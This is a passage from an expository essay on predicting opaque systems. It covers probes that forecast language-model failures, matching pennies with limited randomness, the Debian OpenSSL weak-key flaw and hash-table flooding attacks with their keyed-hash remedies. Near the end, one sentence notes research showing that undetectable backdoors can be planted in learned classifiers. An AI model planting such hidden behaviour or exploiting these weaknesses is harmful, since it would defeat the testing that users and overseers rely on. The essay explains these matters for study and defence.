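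Researchers can also ask a model to predict its own performance. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), language models estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before trying. All of them were overconfident. Newer Claude models tended to be less overconfident, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. The researchers switched off extended reasoning for this test because a model that could reason first might solve the task before giving its estimate.

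### Looking inside the model

Developers who can read a model's intermediate numbers, called activations, may be able to forecast its success better than they could from the question alone. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) tested this on mathematics and programming questions in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*. They recorded a model's activations after it had read a question but before it had written anything. They then trained a probe, here a weighted sum of the activations, to predict whether the answer would be right, and tested it on new questions. For comparison, they trained predictors that used only the question's words or its length. The table gives some of the AUROCs.

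| Model and questions | Probe | Words | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, mathematics | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, programming | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| GPT-OSS-20B with little reasoning, mathematics | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B with much reasoning, mathematics | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

The probe usually gave the best predictions, sometimes by a wide margin, but question length was a better guide in the second row, and the words of the question were better in the third. More reasoning raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 86.6% to 92.0% and made its remaining failures harder to predict with the probe. A more complicated probe recovered most of the loss, with an AUROC of 0.76, so the activations still contained useful information. Lugoloobi and colleagues also used probes to choose a suitable model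 for each question from a group. On one set of mathematics problems, this matched the accuracy of the best model at up to 70% lower cost.

The question and the weights completely determine these activations, so a probe has no information that a copy of the model would lack. Its advantage is that the model has already done part of the computation. How much a probe helps therefore depends on the baseline it is compared with, and counting words is a weak baseline. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which concerns stories, uses a harder test, counting probes as superior only if they beat two predictors that use detailed numerical summaries of the text from a modern language model.

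A successful probe also doesn't have to explain the behaviour it predicts. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small networks on artificial tasks that more than one rule fitted perfectly. For example, if every training list that begins with its largest number also ends with its smallest, a network could learn to check either end. Using only familiar inputs, they examined the networks' attention patterns, which show which parts of the input a network draws on, and successfully predicted which rule each network would follow on new kinds of input. But when they disabled the parts of the network that produced a pattern, they found that the pattern sometimes suppressed the rule it predicted.

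*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) identifies the internal features that cause a model's correct answers on familiar inputs. It then predicts whether the model will answer a new input correctly by checking for the same mechanism.

Predictions of this kind are still difficult for advanced mathematics. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a competition in which entrants are given an olympiad problem that a model has solved and must predict whether the model will also solve altered versions, such as the same triangle problem with different side lengths. In a first trial with one model, a probe was right 58% of the time and a method based on the model's confidence while reasoning was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The margins of error were 7.5 and 10 percentage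 points respectively, so the probe may have been barely better than guessing.

### Whether reliable prediction is enough for trust

Humphreys wrote in 2004 that "we must abandon the insistence on epistemic transparency for computational science" where opacity can't be removed. He recommended improving such models by trial and error and treating the computation as a black box. Statistics supports this approach up to a point. A device that fails once in 1,000 cases has only a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests in a row, so one that passes them probably fails less often than that. Testers can learn this without knowing how the device works. Creel reports that doctors often decline to use opaque diagnostic tools, even ones shown to reduce errors. If a tool does reduce errors, patients are worse off when doctors decline to use it.

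The calculation assumes that future cases resemble the tests. The sealed box might contain a counter that switches the lamp off after a million presses. Inspecting the mechanism would reveal the counter, but 10,000 presses would not. A hospital that buys a new scanner can't be sure that the old record of its diagnostic program still applies, but an engineer who knew which image features the program uses could say whether the new scanner changes them. An adversary who chooses the inputs can look for cases that the tests missed. Rare failures are also hard to rule out, because showing with the same confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion would take about three billion tests.

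Creel argues against settling for a black box mainly because scientists need to explain their results and detect errors that a program itself introduces. Often the only way to check the output of a large computation is to examine how the computer produced it. Creel adds that people affected by automated decisions want reasons. An applicant refused a loan can't tell from the program's 95% success rate whether it misread her income.

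Defenders of black boxes can reply that explanations need testing too. Someone who had seen only the attention patterns in Li and colleagues' networks might have given a plausible but wrong causal explanation. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that fully understanding a model may let people predict its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, but concedes that current methods still have great difficulty detecting when a model will fail to generalise. Until those methods improve, a long record on similar cases will often be better evidence than a partial explanation.

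A record is only useful if somebody can tell which outputs were wrong. Creel describes physicists at the Large Hadron Collider who detect 600 million particle collisions each second, must discard all but about 100 of them, and are considering opaque learned programs for the job. They could save a small random sample of the discarded collisions to estimate how often the program throws away something they were looking for. The sample would be much less likely to help with a rare kind of collision that no theory has described, because it would probably contain no examples, and the physicists might not recognise one if it did.

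## When opaque deterministic behaviour is useful and when an adversary can exploit it

In a contest, it can help to follow a rule that human opponents cannot work out, because they may win by predicting a player's moves and reacting to them. This does not apply to a program that sorts particle collisions, since the collisions do not change in response to what the program has learned.

### Matching pennies

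In matching pennies, two players, Even and Odd, each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails and then reveal their choices together. Even wins a penny from Odd if the two match, and Odd wins one from Even if they differ. The table gives Even's winnings.

| | Odd plays heads | Odd plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| Even plays heads | +1 | −1 |
| Even plays tails | −1 | +1 |

Suppose Odd plays heads with probability q. Even then expects to win q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 pennies a round by playing heads and 1 − 2q by playing tails. If q is 0.6, Even can play heads every time and win an average of a fifth of a penny a round. Even has no way to exploit Odd only when q = 1/2, and by the same reasoning Even must also play heads half the time to avoid being exploited. Choosing at random with equal probabilities is therefore the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies where neither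 player can gain by changing their own strategy alone.

More generally, if Even guesses Odd's next move correctly with probability 1/2 + δ, she wins 2δ pennies a round on average. A predictor that is right 62.5% of the time, like the observer of the letter-printing program who remembers only one letter, would earn a quarter of a penny a round.

A player who wants to toss a fair coin in each of n rounds of matching pennies needs n random bits. Budinich and Fortnow (2011) proved in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* that if he has only b bits, with b smaller than n, an opponent with unlimited computing power can win at least n − b pennies on average. She first lists every sequence of moves that his random bits could produce. In each round, she plays the move that wins against the majority of the remaining sequences, then crosses off those that his actual move rules out.

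The proof counts both money and information. If a share p of the remaining sequences agrees on the next move, with p at least 1/2, Even expects to win 2p − 1 pennies. She also shortens her list. The two gains together satisfy

$$(2p-1)+\left(p\log_2\frac1p+(1-p)\log_2\frac1{1-p}\right)\ge1,$$

where the second bracket is the expected fall in the logarithm of the list's length. That logarithm starts at b and cannot fall below 0, so over n rounds at least n − b of the total gain must come as money.

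Suppose Odd chooses his moves with the program that prints L and H, playing heads for H. Its sixteen starting values amount to four random bits, so Even should win at least 996 pennies on average over 1,000 rounds. She averages 1.5 pennies over the first five rounds, by which time she knows the value of x, and wins all 995 remaining rounds, for an average total of 996.5 pennies.

Even can easily list sixteen sequences, but not the 2^256 that a 256-bit seed allows. Budinich and Fortnow therefore also considered players whose computing time grows no faster than a power of n. If one-way functions exist, both players can choose their moves with a pseudorandom generator whose seed is much shorter than n, and for large enough n neither can gain more than a negligible amount by changing strategy. A strategy that won noticeably often could be used to tell the generator's output from random bits efficiently,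 which is impossible with a good generator. Budinich and Fortnow also show that no such equilibrium is possible if one-way functions do not exist.

A player can use even fewer random bits if he has more computing time than his opponent. Under somewhat stronger assumptions, a number proportional to log n is enough if the opponent's running time stays below a fixed power of n.

*When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (Hubáček, Naor and Ullman, 2015) extends the main results to every two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss and good play requires some randomness, such as rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent with unlimited computing power, the randomness a player needs grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

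### Secret keys and public methods

Even can know the generator's full program and still be unable to predict Odd, as long as Odd keeps the seed secret. Ciphers work the same way. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher system should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. This became known as Kerckhoffs's principle: security should depend on the secrecy of the key, not of the method.

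A secret key is much easier to replace than a secret method. If an army of 10,000 people uses the same machine, any one of them may lose or sell it, and designing another may take years, while choosing a new key takes a moment. Publishing the method also lets outsiders look for faults before an enemy exploits them. Hiding it may still delay an attacker who has to reconstruct it, but users can't tell how long the delay will last.

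Unlike coin tosses, a rule with a secret seed can also be checked afterwards. Suppose a tax office uses a published program and a secret seed to select 1,000 returns for inspection. Taxpayers cannot predict whom it will select. If the office gave a court a sealed copy of the seed beforehand, the court can later rerun the program and confirm that officials did not add an enemy's name to the list.

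### Answers that are easy to check

An opaque machine can be useful outside contests when its answers are easy to check. Suppose a sealed box receives the number 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 and prints two factors, 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. The American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole presented these factors in 1903, and finding them without a computer took great effort. Anyone can check them with one multiplication. The check works however the box found them, even if the box has been wrong before or an enemy built it. Verifiable delay functions are similarly slow to compute but quick to check.

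It can be easy to check a proposed solution but hard to check a claim that no solution, or no better one, exists. If an opaque program proposes a 900-kilometre round trip through 100 towns, anyone can add up the distances, but the total does not show that no shorter trip exists. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to try to colour whole numbers red or blue so that the three numbers in any solution of a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, were never all the same colour. The solver found such a colouring for the numbers up to 7,824, which a short program can check. It also proved that none exists for the numbers up to 7,825, in a proof that took up about 200 terabytes. No person could read the proof, but a separate and much simpler program could check it.

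Mathematicians can now treat some AI systems in the same way. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro, a language model from OpenAI, and Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, together answered a question Paul Erdős had asked about factorials. Whenever a + b = n, the product a! × b! divides n!. Erdős's question was roughly how far a + b can exceed n if a! × b! has to divide only n! × (a + b − n)!. The two systems produced a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a small, fixed program can check every step, so mathematicians can accept the proof without knowing how the systems found it.

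But the checker confirms only that the proof establishes the statement written in Lean. Erdős's wording was unclear, so mathematicians had to reconstruct the question he probably meant and judge whether the formal statement matched it. Many other tasks have no quick check. A doctor who receives a diagnosis from an opaque program may not find out for months whether it was right.

### Being predictable to partners

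Suppose we change matching pennies so that both players win a penny when the coins match and both lose one when they differ. If each tosses a fair coin, their average winnings are zero. If one of them announces that she will always play heads, both can win every round. A player who guesses her partner's move with probability 1/2 + δ still wins an average of 2δ pennies a round, but now her partner wins the same amount.

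Much of everyday computing resembles this second game. A programmer who uses someone else's sorting routine relies on it to give the same result tomorrow, and she loses time if a new version changes the order of tied entries. Drivers similarly want to know which way other cars will turn. Even an opaque program can be useful if its behaviour repeats reliably enough to plan around.

Hubáček, Naor and Ullman found a related difference in repeated games. They prove that if every player has an equilibrium when the game is played once that gives her more than the others could hold her to by all playing against her, then the repeated game has an equilibrium in which the total randomness does not grow with the number of rounds. The result is related to the folk theorem, in which players can follow a predictable plan for most of the game because anyone who departed from it would lose more from later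 punishment than she gained.

A shared secret can make a system predictable to partners and unpredictable to everyone else. For example, two radios can change channel many times a second according to a pseudorandom sequence generated from a secret seed. The receiver has the seed, so it can follow every change. An enemy who lacks the seed and can block one of 50 channels at a time will block the right one about 2% of the time. If the two radios instead chose their channels randomly and independently, the enemy would do no better, but the radios would rarely be on the same channel.

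### A generator with too few seeds

A secret key gives no protection if an attacker can try every possibility. From September 2006 until May 2008, attackers could do this with many keys made on Debian, a free version of the Linux operating system. The fault was in Debian's copy of OpenSSL, a widely used collection of encryption programs. Weimer (2008) announced it in a security advisory, *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator*, which credited Luciano Bello with the discovery.

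*Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco* explains how it happened. A tool for finding programming errors warned that OpenSSL was using memory that no program had yet given a value. The warnings pointed to an instruction that appeared in two almost identical places. Programmers already knew that they could safely switch it off in one place, so it seemed reasonable to a Debian maintainer that the other instruction was unnecessary too. He knew he did not understand the code and asked for advice on an OpenSSL mailing list. But the other instruction mixed unpredictable data into the generator.

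According to *When Private Keys are Public* (Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues, 2009), the faulty version mixed in the length of each block of data but not its contents. Almost the only thing that still varied was the process ID, a number the operating system gives each running program, which had 32,768 possible values. The output also depended on three types of computer and three conditions involving a stored file, which made 294,912 possible keys of each size. Debian's count is 98,301 because it leaves out the file conditions and one process ID that ordinary programs never receive.

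The sound version also took data from the operating system's random number device. In 2014, people discussing a bug report on a Debian mailing list noted that a later version of OpenSSL read 32 bytes (256 bits) when it made a key. If the sound version of 2006 read as much, it had 2^256 (about 10^77) possible seeds. Another Debian message from the same month quotes a manual according to which 128 bits are enough for a 3,072-bit key of a common type. The flaw left 15 bits for each type of computer and file condition.

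An attacker could generate every possible key in hours or days and then look up the secret key for any public key. If Odd had used this generator in 1,000 rounds of matching pennies, an opponent who was unsure only of the process ID could have won at least 985 pennies on average. Statistical tests of the output would probably have missed the flaw, because it reduced the number of starting states but did not damage the rule that turned them into random-looking bits.

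Fixing the program did not fix the keys it had already made, so owners had to replace them one by one. Yilek and colleagues checked more than 50,000 web servers almost daily and found 751 with weak keys. Almost six months later, 30% of the servers that had been vulnerable at the start still had weak keys. Nadia Heninger's *Random number generation done wrong* (2017) reports that another survey in 2013 found such keys on 31,111 computers that accepted remote logins, 0.34% of those with the same type of key.

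### Inputs that slow down a hash table

An adversary can also exploit a deterministic program by choosing its inputs. In *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, Crosby and Wallach (2003) did this with hash tables, which many programs use to store and find data quickly. A hash function assigns each entry, such as a word, to one of many numbered "buckets". To look up a word, the program computes its bucket number and searches only that bucket.

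Suppose a simple hash function numbers the letters of the alphabet from 1 to 26, adds up the numbers for a word's letters, and divides the total by 29. The remainder decides which bucket the word goes into. "Stop" adds up to 70, which leaves a remainder of 12, so it goes into bucket 12. "Post", "spot" and "tops" contain the same letters, so they go there too. If someone stores only rearrangements of the same letters, the program has to compare each new word with all the earlier ones. For n words this takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, or about 4 billion for 90,000 words. If the words were spread evenly over a large table, the program would need hardly any comparisons.

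Crosby and Wallach attacked two versions of the programming language Perl, whose hash functions were better than this one but still deterministic and public. They looked for short strings that left the function's internal number at zero, where it had started. Joining such strings in any order also gives zero. In half an hour of computing, they found 46 such strings for the older version. Joining these in threes gives 46³ = 97,336 longer strings, all with the same hash number. They then timed each version on about 90,000 strings designed for it.

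| Strings designed to slow | Time in Perl 5.6.1 | Time in Perl 5.8.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Perl 5.6.1 | 6,506 seconds | under 2 seconds |
| Perl 5.8.0 | under 2 seconds | 6,838 seconds |

The same strings that kept one version busy for almost two hours were harmless to the other. In another experiment, chosen messages slowed Bro, a program that watches networks for intruders, from about 1,200 messages a second to 24. A sender using less bandwidth than a telephone modem could make Bro miss 71% of its traffic, perhaps including a second attack. Squid, a program that stores copies of web pages, slowed much less, taking 14.6 minutes instead of 10.6 to load about 143,000 addresses.

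Like Kerckhoffs, Crosby and Wallach assume that the attacker has the program's source code. Their main remedy is to choose a secret random key whenever the program starts and make the hash function depend on it. For two-letter words, the function could multiply the first letter by a key k between 0 and 28 before adding the second. "On" and "no" collide if 15k + 14 and 14k + 15 leave the same remainder after division by 29, which happens only when k is 1. Any two different words collide for at most one of the 29 keys, so an attacker who does not know the key cannot pick a pair that is likely to collide.

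Hash functions with this kind of guarantee are called universal. Suppose a table has about a million (2^20) buckets and any two strings collide with a probability of at most one in 2^20. An attacker who chooses 90,000 strings without knowing the key then causes at most about 3,900 pairwise collisions on average, instead of 4 billion. In one speed test, a universal function processed 33 megabytes a second, compared with 50 for a very simple function that offers no protection.

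Without a secret key, even a complicated hash function doesn't prevent an adversary from finding strings that share a bucket. Crosby and Wallach could find about five such strings a second under MD5, a cryptographic hash function, because a table has far fewer buckets than MD5 has outputs. Even a keyed function may become vulnerable if the program's response times gradually reveal which strings collide. In 2012 Jean-Philippe Aumasson and Daniel Bernstein published SipHash, a fast keyed function designed so that its outputs look random to anyone without the key, and Python later adopted it.

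### Why random tests miss chosen inputs

Testing Perl with random strings would almost certainly never have revealed the problem. With 1,000 buckets, the chance that even ten random strings all land in the same one is (1/1,000)^9, or one in 10^27. Yet Crosby and Wallach could produce the failure whenever they liked.

If a system passes n tests without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. For a million tests, that is three in a million. But this bound applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests, and an adversary chooses inputs differently.

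In the programming language Java, the absolute-value function for 64-bit whole numbers returns a negative number for exactly one of its 2^64 possible inputs. These numbers range from −2^63 to 2^63 − 1, so the function can turn −5 into 5 but cannot turn −2^63 into 2^63, which is just outside the range. It returns −2^63 instead. A million random tests would have about a one in 18 trillion chance of including this input.

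Suppose a programmer uses this function in a hash table with 1,000 buckets. To choose a bucket, she takes the absolute value of the 64-bit hash number and keeps the remainder after division by 1,000. For −2^63, Java gives bucket −808, which does not exist, so the program stops with an error. This would probably never happen in ordinary use. But if the hash function is public and simple enough to work backwards, an attacker can construct a string with that hash number and send it to stop the program. Because the program is deterministic, the same string works every time on every server that runs the same code.

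Random tests could not distinguish the Java program from a machine that fails at random once in 2^64 runs, whatever the input, because both fail equally rarely. An adversary could not exploit the machine's random failures, because no input would make one more likely.

Testers can choose inputs too, and an experienced one would find the fault in a few minutes by trying the largest and smallest numbers. Choosing good tests for an opaque system is harder because nobody knows where its unusual cases are. Small deliberate changes to a picture, which a person would hardly notice, can make an image-recognition network give a wrong answer. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a dishonest developer could plant behaviour in a learned classifier that no efficient test of the classifier's answers would detect.

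### Proof, restricted inputs and secret randomness

Formal verification proves that a program has a property for every input, instead of testing a sample. To verify the absolute-value function, an engineer would try to prove that its result is never negative. The proof would fail for −2^63, and a verification tool could report this exception. Rice's theorem rules out a tool that settles such questions for all programs, but many individual programs are simple enough to verify.

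A proof covers only the property that someone wrote down. During the attack, Perl's tables took two hours but still stored and found every string correctly, so a proof of correct results would not have ruled the attack out. For an image-recognition network, the property is hard even to state, because nobody has an exact definition of which pictures show a cat.

Engineers can also restrict the inputs. If a component accepts only 16-bit numbers, a computer can test all 65,536 of them. Limiting the number of items a program handles helps too. The web server Apache accepts at most 100 header fields in a request by default, so even a method that compares every pair needs at most 4,950 comparisons. A program by Daniel Bernstein for looking up internet addresses stops searching a bucket after 100 entries and treats the address as missing. But limits have to be strict enough. Crosby and Wallach mention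 a report that 400 messages a second could overload a powerful Linux server even though the table under attack had a size limit.

Secret randomness protects against an adversary when each input causes trouble for only a few seeds, as with a keyed hash function. It can sometimes also protect the user of an opaque program that always fails on certain inputs. Suppose a sealed box should multiply numbers by 7 and keep the last two digits, but it gives a wrong answer for 12. To compute 7 × 12, the user picks a secret random number between 0 and 99, such as 35, and enters 12 + 35 = 47 and 35 into the box separately. The box returns 29 and 45. Subtracting gives −16, and adding 100 gives the correct answer, 84.

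Each question on its own is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, so even someone who chose the 12 can't steer the user towards the bad input. If the box is wrong for a fraction p of inputs, this method fails with probability at most 2p for any number the adversary chooses. If three million random tests find no errors, the user can be 95% confident that p is at most about one in a million, and therefore that the failure rate on chosen inputs is at most about two in a million. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld described such methods in 1990. The methods depend on a mathematical relationship between the answers to different questions, which multiplication has and most learned classifiers do not. They also require a box whose answer to the second question doesn't depend on the first, so its repeatable behaviour protects the user here.

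Choosing a new random value at each start makes a program harder for its own programmers to predict. In Python, the random hash key can change the order in which a program goes through a set of words, so a fault may appear on one run and vanish on the next. Python therefore lets programmers fix the key while they look for the fault. On a public server, the key should be random and secret, because an attacker who knew it could choose strings whose hashes collide.
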